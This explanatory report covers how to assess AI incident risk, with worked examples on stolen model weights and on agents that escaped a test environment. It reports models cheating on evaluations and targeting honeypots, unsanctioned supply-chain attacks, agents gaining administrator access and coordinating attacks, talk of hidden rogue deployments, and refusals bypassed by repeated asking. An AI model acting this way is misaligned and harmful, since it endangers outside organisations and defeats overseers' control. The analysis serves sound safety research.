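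A pass can also mislead, because the model may have cheated or seen the answers in training. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recent flaws.

Even a genuine pass shows only that the model can do something. It doesn't show whether people will use that ability, which can take months to become clear. In September 2026, cyberattacks had still not risen to match the models' progress. By November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), but none exploited new weaknesses. Attackers were using AI to do familiar things faster and more cheaply, and most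 of what Zero Energy measured had yet to appear in real attacks.

Evaluators need to test an AI system's behaviour to find out whether it would use an ability on its own initiative. After the July attack, OpenAI added honeypots to the hardest ExploitGym tasks, placing tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after these targets in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions. Astra, which OpenAI called its most aligned model to date, never went after them.

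Four weeks later, AISI published a different result. In its simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks 29.2% of the time (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*), more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks plant malicious code in software that other people rely on. Both results can be right, because a model may respect one kind of limit and ignore another. But for a model that solved Zero Energy in every completed run, the probability of an attack depends mainly on how likely it is to try, and the two tests give estimates of zero and almost a third.

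## What the absence of harm shows

People often learn within days that an event hurt nobody, while a capability test takes weeks. The absence of harm is evidence about the risk, but it is weaker evidence than most people think, and psychologists have measured part of this error.

### Judging a decision by its result

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose a bypass operation for a man with chest pain. The operation would add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the doctor had the same information in both versions. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, the students rated decisions an average of 0.70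 points higher when the result was good.

The students may have suspected that the doctor knew more than the description said, so Baron and Hershey ran another experiment with gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. A man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. Participants rated his choice on a scale from −30 to 30, giving it 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost.

Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to remove it. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether results should count, and seven said they should not. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, yet all four had rated the successes higher.

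Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a larger gap than in the original study. Most said that the result should count. The 44 who disagreed still gave higher ratings after a success (1.71) than after a failure (0.96). FORRT's database entry *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* lists this successful replication as the only one.

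The same bias could affect judgements of an AI developer. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a hacking test did not need to stop. If the agents had found nothing worth attacking, that advice would probably look sensible today.

Results are sometimes legitimate evidence, though. In Baron and Hershey's example of drawing cards from a deck, you learn something from each draw if you don't know how many of the cards are red, but nothing if you know it's an ordinary deck and put each card back. An assessor of AI events almost never knows the odds of harm beforehand, so a harmless ending should count as some evidence that the risk was lower.

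### Why near misses reassure people

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students, NASA employees, and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by chance. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one. In a later experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same data on failures but gave only one group a paragraph about near misses. That group tended to choose the riskier option.

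These people felt safer without necessarily believing that failure had become less likely. Writing down a probability may therefore not prevent this feeling from driving a decision, because a committee could record a sound estimate and still act on how safe its members feel.

A near miss can make people more or less cautious, depending on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people underestimate later danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Dillon's *Close encounters* calls this a "resilient" near miss, as opposed to a "vulnerable" one, which people see as a disaster that almost happened. If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, residents can see it either way. People who hear how the event almost caused harm are more likely to protect themselves next time.

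The wording of an incident report may therefore change the response to it. Someone reporting the attack on Hugging Face could truthfully write "The agents accessed only five customer datasets" or "The agents gained administrator access to part of the company's infrastructure." A regulator should want both sentences in the report.

Much of this research comes from one small group, and the evidence from outside it is mixed. *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near-misses* describes two experiments, with 51 and 104 people, in which players who narrowly missed a large penalty on a wheel of fortune felt luckier. But Dillon also cites Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's 1998 study of South Carolina residents who evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which then missed them. The needless evacuation played only a minor role in their decisions when Hurricane Fran approached later that season.

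### The rule of three

Statistics gives a limit on what a harmless record can prove. Suppose each of n independent events has the same chance p of ending in catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is:

P(no catastrophe in n events) = (1 − p)^n

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the chance of n events without a catastrophe, (1 − p)^n, equals 5%. If p were higher, a run this long without a catastrophe would have less than a 5% chance of happening. For n above about 30, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

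| Events without a catastrophe | 95% upper limit on the chance per event |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

After 100 harmless events, a 3% chance of catastrophe in each is still possible, but the record fits a chance of zero even better. An estimate near 3% therefore needs other evidence, and so does an estimate of 1 in 10,000.

California's complaint against OpenAI alleges more than 80 losses of control during testing. If they were 80 independent and comparable events, the absence of catastrophe would limit the chance of catastrophe to about 3.7% per event. That limit depends heavily on independence. The roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face shared a message board, a way out and a target, so they are much closer to one event than to 700 separate ones. The limit for one event is 95%, compared with 0.4% for 700.

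A company cannot get a better answer about next year by counting more trivial events. Anthropic's review of 141,000 test logs found three break-ins to real systems and no catastrophe. Counting every test gives an upper limit of only about 2 in 100,000 on the chance of catastrophe per test. But if the chance were that high, the next 141,000 tests would, by definition, have a 95% chance of producing at least one catastrophe. The same is true for any number of tests, provided the next set is the same size.

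By Bayes' rule, one harmless ending should change an estimate very little. The regulator in the earlier example raised the probability of weak safeguards from 10% to 47% after a single escape. Suppose one escape in 100 ends in catastrophe when safeguards are weak, and one in 10,000 when they are strong. A harmless ending is then 99% likely with weak safeguards and 99.99% likely with strong ones, so learning that nobody was hurt lowers the regulator's estimate from 47.1% to 46.8%.

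### When past events are not comparable

The rule of three assumes that the chance of harm stays the same, which is a poor assumption for AI. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved AISI's hardest network test, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it every time. A harmless escape by the older model is therefore weak evidence that an escape by the newer one would be harmless.

If only the last 10 of 100 harmless events involved models as able as today's, an assessor who discards the other 90 gets an upper limit of 26% on the chance of catastrophe per event, rather than 3%. Discarding them wastes some information, so the assessor could instead keep all 100 and assume a trend in the risk. If the chance of catastrophe doubles after every 20 events as models improve, the upper limit for the next event is about 15%.

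Change can also lower the risk. If a developer has fixed the flaw that the earlier agents used, the old record overstates the current risk. But a published account of one escape may help an attacker arrange another.

Nuclear analysts disagree about how far to pool the records of different plants. Wheatley and colleagues count five core damage accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, or 3.3 per 10,000. They acknowledge that this average applies to no particular plant and doesn't describe the present, since plants have become safer. Some critics regard every reactor as unique. Defenders of pooling reply that most reactors belong to one generation, come from a few vendors and face similar hazards. Pooling is harder to defend for AI models, because their abilities can change greatly within a few months.

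Sattison warns against reading overall risk trends from the American precursor reports because the way people count events can change. An AI company that improves its monitoring will likewise find more escapes, so its record may appear to get worse even though its safeguards have improved.

### Safeguards or luck

A company may conclude from a long run of near misses that its safeguards work. Critics who say it is using up its luck usually mean that each event carried a substantial chance of catastrophe and that the company keeps taking that chance. Luck isn't literally used up, since independent events don't become more dangerous because earlier ones ended well. But if each event carries a 3% chance of catastrophe, ten more carry a 26% chance of at least one.

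The count of harmless events can't settle this argument, but the way each event stopped often can.

Suppose AI agents have escaped 20 times at each of two companies without causing serious harm. At the first, a monitor detected the agents and shut them down every time. At the second, the monitor did so 15 times, and the other five times the agents happened to run out of computing time before they did any damage. With no failures in 20 escapes, the first monitor's failure rate is probably no higher than about 14%, while the second monitor has failed a quarter of the time. An assessor should record those five escapes as failures of the monitor.

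Events that got past some safeguards but not others are even more useful. For example, a company might have three safeguards in a row and 100 escapes. The first safeguard stops 90, the second stops nine of the remaining ten, and the third stops the last one. The first two each stopped 90% of what reached them. If the third is as good, about 1 escape in 1,000 will get past all three, far below the 3% that the rule of three allows. But the third safeguard has been tested only once, and the estimate also assumes that the three don't share a weakness.

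In some cases it is hard to tell whether luck or a reliable safeguard prevented harm. At Davis-Besse, only the steel lining of the corroded reactor held back the coolant. Engineers had designed the lining to resist corrosion, not to contain the pressure alone, so this was mostly luck. At Fukushima Daini in 2011, the tsunami flooded the plant but one of four outside power lines survived, and according to Wheatley and colleagues the operators' outstanding work then prevented core damage. Next time, the plant might have equally skilled operators but no surviving power line.

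A reasonable test is whether the company could have said beforehand what would stop the event, and whether the same thing would also stop a slightly different event. The NRC applies a similar standard to improvised rescues. Companies should write down in advance which safeguard should stop which kind of event, because afterwards almost any lucky stop can be described as part of the plan. If nobody knows why an event stopped, as with the many agents that went silent at once on July 12, the assessor shouldn't credit a safeguard.

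### False nuclear alarms

The longest-running debate about whether safeguards or luck prevented harm concerns nuclear war. Early warning systems have reported nonexistent missiles several times. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on live American warning computers as a Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars, a step meant to catch false alarms, and found no missiles. In September 1983, the outcome depended much more on who was on duty. A Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false partly because he expected a real attack to be larger.

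*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses fault trees to model this risk. It estimates how often false alarms occur, how often the two countries are in a crisis, and how likely leaders are to launch missiles in response to an alarm.

Take five serious false alarms in 35 years, or one every seven years. None led to a launch, but five harmless events limit the chance of a launch only to 45% per alarm. The analyst therefore has to use judgement. Suppose leaders would launch after 1% of alarms in calm times and 10% in a crisis, and that crises take up 5% of the time:

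Annual risk = 1/7 × (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10%) ≈ 0.2%

At that rate, the chance of 35 years without such a war is about 93%. If both launch probabilities were ten times lower, the chance would be above 99%, so decades of peace are very weak evidence for the lower estimate over the higher one.

Critics of alarming estimates of nuclear risk dispute how those estimates judge leaders. Bruno Tertrais, in *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017), attributes the absence of nuclear war to human prudence and effective control of the weapons. In his view, an alarm that officers recognised as false is a success for the system. Benoît Pelopidas, in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), argues that experts have been too confident in that control and have neglected the role of luck. Better statistics won't resolve this, because the two sides disagree about what stopped each event from leading to war. Historians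 can narrow the disagreement by finding out who checked what, and when.

### Disasters that leave no observers

Nobody can look back on the extinction of their own species, so every civilisation that examines its past will find that it survived, whether the risk of extinction was high or low. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who ignore this will underestimate the risk of such disasters.

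Others think survival is still evidence of safety. Suppose 100 civilisations each face a 50% chance of extinction and another 100 each face a 1% chance. On average, 50 of the first group and 99 of the second survive, so a randomly chosen survivor has about a 66% chance of belonging to the safer group. The philosopher John Leslie gives the example of a prisoner who lives because every member of a firing squad missed. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but may still sensibly suspect that the squad meant to miss. Philosophers have not settled the dispute, which is partly over whether to reason as though we were drawn at random from many possible observers.

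The fact that only survivors can record a disaster matters little for most findings under SB 53. A disaster that kills 51 people or causes just over $1 billion in damage leaves almost everyone alive to record it, so its absence from the record is ordinary evidence about the risk.

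## Worked example: stolen model weights

Suppose a company discovers in December that intruders copied the weights of its best model in August. Nobody has linked an attack to the stolen copy. Under SB 53, the company doesn't have to report the theft unless someone is hurt as a result, but it still wants to know whether the theft raised catastrophic risk, and by how much.

Four months without known harm are weak evidence that the theft was harmless. The company can't see what anyone does with the copy, and an attack planned with its help might look like any other attack. Matias and Zhang (2026) similarly point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trouble observing incidents.

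### Why the risk continues

The company can't get the copy back. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that a developer can ask websites to stop distributing an open model, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. The same is true of stolen copies.

The thief also escapes the developer's filters and monitoring, and can train away the model's refusals. Sometimes that training is unnecessary. In the tests behind AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

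Harm may come long after the theft, and from someone other than the thief. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced that it had hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. In April 2017 it published one of them, EternalBlue. Within eleven weeks, other attackers had used EternalBlue in WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals, and NotPetya, which caused about $10 billion in damage. An assessor who closed the case at the end of 2016 because nothing had happened would have missed a loss ten times SB 53's threshold.

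### What limits the risk

To run a stolen model, a thief needs its architecture, but may be able to work it out from the weights. The thief also has to pay for computing, which RAND (2024) estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models process. AISI's longer hacking tests used up to 100 million tokens per attempt, which cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A thief would pay a different price because they would have to find their own data centre, but costs of this order would stop few criminal groups.

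Skill is a bigger obstacle. Epoch AI used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox through flaws whose fixes were public but had not yet reached users (Lee 2026, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*). Each working attack cost about $1,000. Once a victim visited a website, the attacker could copy files from the victim's computer. But Lambert (2026) observes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that finding such a flaw is one step of several. The attacker still has to bring the right people to the website, and using their files to cause a disaster takes many more steps.

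GLM-5.3 also illustrates the third limit. Anyone can download it, so whatever a thief could have done with it is not a result of the theft.

### The calculation

Kapoor and colleagues call the extra risk from a model, compared with what people could already do without it, its **marginal risk**. They had deliberate releases in mind, and found that six of the seven studies of misuse they reviewed left part of the comparison incomplete. The same idea gives a formula for a theft:

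Added risk = P(a dangerous actor obtains a usable copy) × P(it attempts an attack before equal models are public) × [P(success with the stolen model) − P(success with the best alternative)]

"Attack" here means an attempt at something that would cross SB 53's threshold, and a "dangerous actor" is one that might launch an attack. The first probability is below 1 even though the theft has already happened, because the thief may be harmless or the files may be unusable.

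Suppose the company puts the first probability at 30% and the second at 2%. It thinks an attack would succeed 5% of the time with the stolen model and 3% of the time with the best alternative. All of these numbers are invented. The added risk is:

0.3 × 0.02 × (0.05 − 0.03) = 1.2 in 10,000

Other assessors could reasonably choose different inputs:

| Estimate | Usable copy | Attempt in time | Gain in success | Added risk, per 10,000 |
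|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.3 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.2 |
| High | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 27 |

The high estimate is 90 times the low one because the high and low values differ by a factor of five for the chance of an attempt and by a factor of 18 for the gain in success. If the company can fund only one investigation, it should usually investigate the gain in success.

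That investigation may be fairly inexpensive. Testers would train both the stolen model and the best public one not to refuse, then run the same simulated attack with each. Suppose the public model succeeds 3% of the time. If the stolen model succeeds 12% of the time, as the high estimate implies, about 130 runs with each model would have an 80% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. At $85 a run, that comes to about $22,000. Telling 5% from 3% would take about 1,500 runs with each model, and telling 3.5% from 3% would take about 20,000. So the company could soon find out whether the high estimate is plausible, but it might never be able to distinguish the low one from zero. The test can cover only some of the steps to a catastrophe, and the company would still have to estimate the rest.

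OpenAI made a comparison of this kind in August 2025, before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models. It trained the larger model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. The trained model was still less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, but it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology with open-weight models. Other open-weight models were the better comparison for someone who wanted a copy that no company could monitor or switch off.

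For some attackers, the best alternative to stolen weights may be the same closed model, used through its developer's ordinary service and tricked into helping. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed model is safe, because its safeguards can fail. If such a trick works reliably, the theft adds less risk than a comparison with open-weight models suggests. It still adds some, because the developer can fix the weakness or close the account of an attacker who relies on the service.

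### Who has the copy

The thief's identity affects every term in the formula, and the method of theft gives some clues about who the thief is. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff to a military takeover. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods somewhere. RAND also sorted attackers into five groups, from amateurs to the most capable states working on a top priority, and defined five matching security levels. Level 3, for instance, should stop criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees.

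Eight of the 38 methods are probably feasible only for the two strongest groups, which are mostly states. If investigators find that the thief used one of these, a criminal gang is an unlikely suspect. They learn much less from a theft that began with an exposed password, because states use exposed passwords too.

In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading developers were finishing Level 2 and moving towards Level 3. If that is right, a weaker attacker, such as a gang or an employee, could still have stolen the weights. But the estimate is one person's guess, and companies don't publish such ratings.

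RAND's scores describe how feasible each method is against an average technology company with basic security. They are not probabilities that can go into the formula, and a successful method may be only one part of a longer theft. An assessor can use the scores to rank suspects but not to justify the 30% figure.

An assessor also cannot get that figure by counting known thefts. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

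### How long the stolen model's lead lasts

The deadline for the second probability in the formula is the day an equally capable model becomes public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long that usually takes by finding, for each major open-weight release, when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a general index of ability. Several leading releases were two to six months behind. The best open-weight model in early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had come out.

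Other measures of general ability give slightly longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a lag of about 4.4 months when measured by the length of tasks models can finish.

For hacking, the lag seems to be longer still. In July, AISI estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. *How far behind are open models?* reports a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare for public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide for judging a theft.

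The added risk is nearly proportional to the lag. If the chance of an attempt is 0.5% a month, it is about 2% over four months and 4% over eight, so the added risk doubles from 1.2 to 2.4 in 10,000.

The stolen model's advantage shrinks before the deadline, as public models catch up in steps. If it falls steadily from two percentage points to zero, it averages one point over the period, and the added risk is half what it would be if the advantage stayed at two points throughout. An assessor should therefore use the average advantage over the period, not the advantage on the day of the theft.

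Raschka's figures could also understate the thief's lead in some cases. He counts from the day a closed model was released to the public, and points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a thief takes a model three months before its release, and an open model matches it four months after the release, the thief's lead lasts seven months.

Defenders can use the same period. AISI describes the lag as time for people with access to the best closed models to prepare. A company whose model was stolen can help by letting software makers use its own copy to find and patch the flaws that the thief's copy would find. Attacks using the stolen model are then less likely to succeed, even though nothing can be done to the thief's copy itself.

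### What earlier leaks show

RAND counts one known case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. The clear case is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. By the middle of March, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops, and a Stanford team had turned it into a chatbot for less than $600. Meta tried to get copies taken down but had little success. In July it published the weights of the successor, Llama 2.

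In the other case, a model from the French company Mistral appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. A company's security therefore has to cover everyone it gives a copy to.

No catastrophe followed either leak, but both models raised an attacker's chance of causing one by close to zero. We can therefore learn almost nothing from these leaks about the theft of a model that can break into a company's network unaided. They are better evidence of how fast a leaked model can spread, since people were sharing and adapting LLaMA within weeks.

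Lambert thinks the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published the weights of Claude Mythos in April 2026. He expects there would have been more cyberattacks, but that this would have sped up existing trends rather than created a new kind of risk. His evidence is that GLM-5.3 later reached about the same ability, and more than a month after its weights were released, there was little public sign of serious harm. Others had predicted much worse, including the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

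Soon after Lambert first made this argument, a wave of critical software flaws became public in what people called "Black October". At the end of the month he wrote that he still largely held this view but was nervous about it.

A difference in timing weakens Lambert's comparison. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had had several months to find and patch flaws with the help of the best closed models, but in April they had barely started. Attacks using the same ability would probably have succeeded more often then, so a quiet month after a public release in the autumn doesn't show that a theft in the spring would have been harmless. Although his evidence is thin, Lambert could still be right about the theft, because a theft may give the model to one group while a public release gives it to everybody.

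Unauthorized use of a model is less serious than theft of its weights because the developer can end the access. In 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, outsiders used Claude Mythos while Anthropic was restricting access to it, with the help of information from a breach at Mercor, a contractor to AI companies. An assessor should count such an incident as a leak of weights only if somebody also copied the files.

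### Whether each theft excuses the next

Comparing every stolen model with the best public one can make each theft look minor while the total risk keeps growing. Thieves might post ten stolen models online, one after another, each raising an attacker's chance of success by half a percentage point over the one before. Ten assessors, each reviewing one theft, could all call the increase immaterial, even though the attacker's chance of success rose from 3% to 8% over the ten thefts.

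The comparison can also fail when two thefts happen at once. Suppose the same thief takes equally capable models from two companies on the same night. Without either one of the thefts, the thief would still have had the other model, so by this comparison neither theft added any risk. Yet if neither had happened, the risk would have been 1.2 in 10,000 lower.

A defender of marginal risk can reply that it measures only how much difference one event made. If a stolen model really is no better than one anybody can download, then blaming the theft for the danger would be a mistake, and hunting down the copy would waste money. Kapoor and colleagues don't present their method as a complete basis for decisions about releasing models, and they acknowledge that it can't cover risks nobody has thought of.

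This reply is right about the single theft, but it leaves nobody responsible for the total risk. Somebody has to track that separately, against a fixed baseline such as the models that were public on a particular date. Overlapping thefts also need a joint estimate, for the same reason that NRC analysts considered the faults at Davis-Besse together. If the joint estimate is 1.2 in 10,000, the two companies can argue about how to divide it, but neither can honestly report zero without also reporting the joint estimate.

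### Thefts by states

A state is the thief most likely to have a usable copy, but it may also be the least likely to use it for a mass disaster. It also has good alternatives to the stolen model, including its own hackers and often its own models. Suppose the copy is certain to work, the chance that the state attempts a mass disaster is 0.1%, and the model raises the chance of success by one percentage point. The added risk is then 0.1 in 10,000, less than a tenth of the middle estimate above.

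But the state could lose its copy to someone else. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security. If there is a 10% chance that the copy passes from the state to a criminal group, and the middle estimates apply to that group, this path adds a risk of 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.4 in 10,000, which is four times the risk from the state's own use. The chance of a deliberate attack would also rise sharply if the two countries came close to war, so an assessor should revisit the 0.1% estimate when relations change.

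### Losses that don't look like misuse

A thief may want a model's weights to help build a better model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, and warns that stealing these could save a rival years of work. Weights can reveal some of these techniques, so the two kinds of theft overlap.

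Know-how can also leak when no weights are stolen. In 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed their technology. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, partly because the hacker seemed to have no ties to a government.

Rivals can also collect a model's answers in bulk and train another model on them, which is called distillation. In September 2026, American security agencies said that six AI companies based in China had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). The next month, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) described a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move a model's reasoning into other models, which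 could have made distillation cheaper.

The formula for stolen weights leaves all of this out, because none of it requires anyone to attempt an attack. It could still add more risk than misuse does. Suppose a theft helps a rival publish a dangerous model three months earlier than it otherwise would, and catastrophic risk is higher by 10 in 10,000 a year while such a model is public. The theft then adds 2.5 in 10,000 by this path alone, about twice the middle estimate for misuse.

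Both of those inputs are harder to estimate than anything in the formula. A company can test how much its model helps an attacker, but it can't rerun a rival's research to see how it would have gone without the stolen weights. It may also be unclear whether the rival's progress raises the risk at all, since defenders could use the new model too. The company should estimate this path separately and show the result beside the figure for misuse. If it leaves the path out, readers will take 1.2 in 10,000 as the total added risk.

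## Worked example: AI agents that left their test environment

A company can shut down escaped agents, but not a stolen copy of its model. By the end of July 2026, OpenAI had stopped every known version of the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, and nobody had been hurt. The attack may therefore have added little risk, even if it came close to a disaster or revealed a serious danger. The probabilities of catastrophe below are illustrative.

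### What the attack left behind

Added risk depends on what continued after Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13. The clearest example is leftover key material that let other agents regain administrator access on July 19. OpenAI explains that those agents could create new credentials at will, so they didn't need to keep any program running on the package server. Those agents also set up public entry points that may have exposed part of OpenAI's internal system to the internet.

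OpenAI then removed the package server from its research environment and began rebuilding the compromised cluster. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main research model and any models derived from it. It also moved the weights to restricted storage. These steps dealt with the access that OpenAI knew about, but agents may have left something that nobody has found.

In a post quoted in Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that the public evidence is consistent with the agents having set up lasting hidden operations inside OpenAI after July 12, or even having copied out their own weights. He doubted that either had happened, because the consequences would be obvious by now. That is weak reassurance, because the agents were trying to fool a scorer, and a surviving copy with the same aim might do nothing that outsiders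 would notice.

The attack did not itself add risk by training any model to attack, because the July runs were tests, which don't alter a model's weights. The harmful training came earlier, when OpenAI trained the main model while the first message board was in use. OpenAI found that serious forms of unauthorised sharing between agents rose sharply over one training run. An assessor who dates the event from July should count this increase as revealed risk, while one who dates it from May could count some of it as added risk.

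Finally, other people can copy what the agents did. OpenAI expects attackers to refine groups of agents like these and use them deliberately. Attackers would probably have thought of this anyway as models improved, so the event may only have made such attacks happen sooner.

| Effect of the event | Illustrative calculation | Change over two years, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden copy survives | 0.8% chance × 1 in 100 | +0.8 |
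| Attackers imitate the agents sooner | One month earlier × 6 in 10,000 a year | +0.5 |
| OpenAI repairs its safeguards | One fifth of a risk of 10 in 10,000 | −2.0 |
| Total | | −0.7 |

The 0.8% comes from the earlier example, in which an assessor searched the records for a hidden copy and found nothing. Without that search, the figure would be 2% and the total would be +0.5 instead of −0.7. Whether the attack raised or lowered the risk could therefore depend on whether someone has searched the records.

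Repairs belong in the total because the event caused them, but an assessor should report them separately. Otherwise, a company could claim that its worst scares improved safety the most, since they led to the most repairs. OpenAI might also have made some of the repairs anyway, because it says many of its new alignment methods were in development well before the incident.

### How close it came to a catastrophe

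An event tree can start on July 8, when agents got back online. As in the nuclear analyses, the steps that happened count as certain. Each percentage is the chance of that step, given that the steps above it happened.

| Step towards a catastrophe | What happened in July | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents stay online for days without OpenAI stopping them | Happened | 100% | 100% | 100% |
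| They break into another organisation | Happened | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| They turn to something that could cause a disaster, on purpose or as a side effect | The path stopped here, but not by design | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5% |
| They gain control of systems on which many lives or $1 billion depend | Not reached | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Defenders fail to stop them in time | Not reached, though Hugging Face's defences worked as designed against the smaller attack | 5% | 20% | 50% |
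| **Catastrophes per 10,000 such escapes** | | **0.005** | **0.5** | **50** |

With the middle values, out of a million such escapes, agents would turn to something disastrous in 5,000, gain control of critical systems in 250 and get past the defenders in 50.

The path stopped at the third step because the agents cared about a test score, and no safeguard kept their aims that narrow. Some agents did show restraint. OpenAI quotes agents that refused to join the attack, and one that rejected a plan to email a dataset's owner. But Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of 533 agents active on the message board around the height of the attack quickly joined in. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Platformer notes that the investigators' search found only three to six agents that briefly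 considered alerting a human, and none did. An assessor shouldn't count such unreliable restraint as a layer of protection.

Agents can also do damage without intending to. On July 4, agents used OpenAI's package server so heavily that it went down. On July 13, agents altered a private code repository at Hugging Face and opened a draft request to merge the change. OpenAI says the change only triggered a test signal and never reached production. But many people depend on Hugging Face's software, so harmful code there could have spread well beyond the company.

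Inside OpenAI, luck may have mattered more. Agents replaced a trusted software image in the package server's cache with one they controlled. If OpenAI's test system had started or restarted a machine that used that image, the agents' version could have run automatically. OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.

Hugging Face's monitoring and lockout were safeguards that worked as designed. OpenAI's alert on July 19 also worked, but it came too late to protect Hugging Face. The drop in activity on July 12 is unexplained, so it should not be credited to a safeguard. Wijk and colleagues think the attack also faded because the agents had learned little about the scorer, which was not the result of a safeguard either.

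The high estimate is 10,000 times the low one. The third step, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, accounts for a factor of 50, so an investigation should start there. The outside investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data. Both would help answer the excluded question.

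The tree also leaves out a path that runs through the AI company itself. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the outside investigators, worries about a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It could draw in newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gain control as the company hands more work to AI. The agents that gained administrator access to OpenAI's research cluster in July had started down this path.

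Suppose there was a 2% chance that agents like these would set up a lasting hidden deployment, a 5% chance that it would survive the company's search, and a 1% chance that it would then grow into a catastrophe. This path would raise the middle estimate by 0.1 in 10,000, to 0.6 in 10,000. Adding it makes the estimate more complete but hardly more reliable, because there is almost no evidence for the 1% figure.

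### What experts believed in May

Judging revealed risk requires a record of what people believed before the event. METR published an unusually good one, the *Frontier Risk Report*, in May 2026. For the report, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings.

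| METR's finding in May | What the July attack showed |
|---|---|
| Agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment | Agents ran their own commands on machines at Hugging Face and Modal without permission |
| They could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down | Hardly tested, because OpenAI was not looking for one until July 19 |
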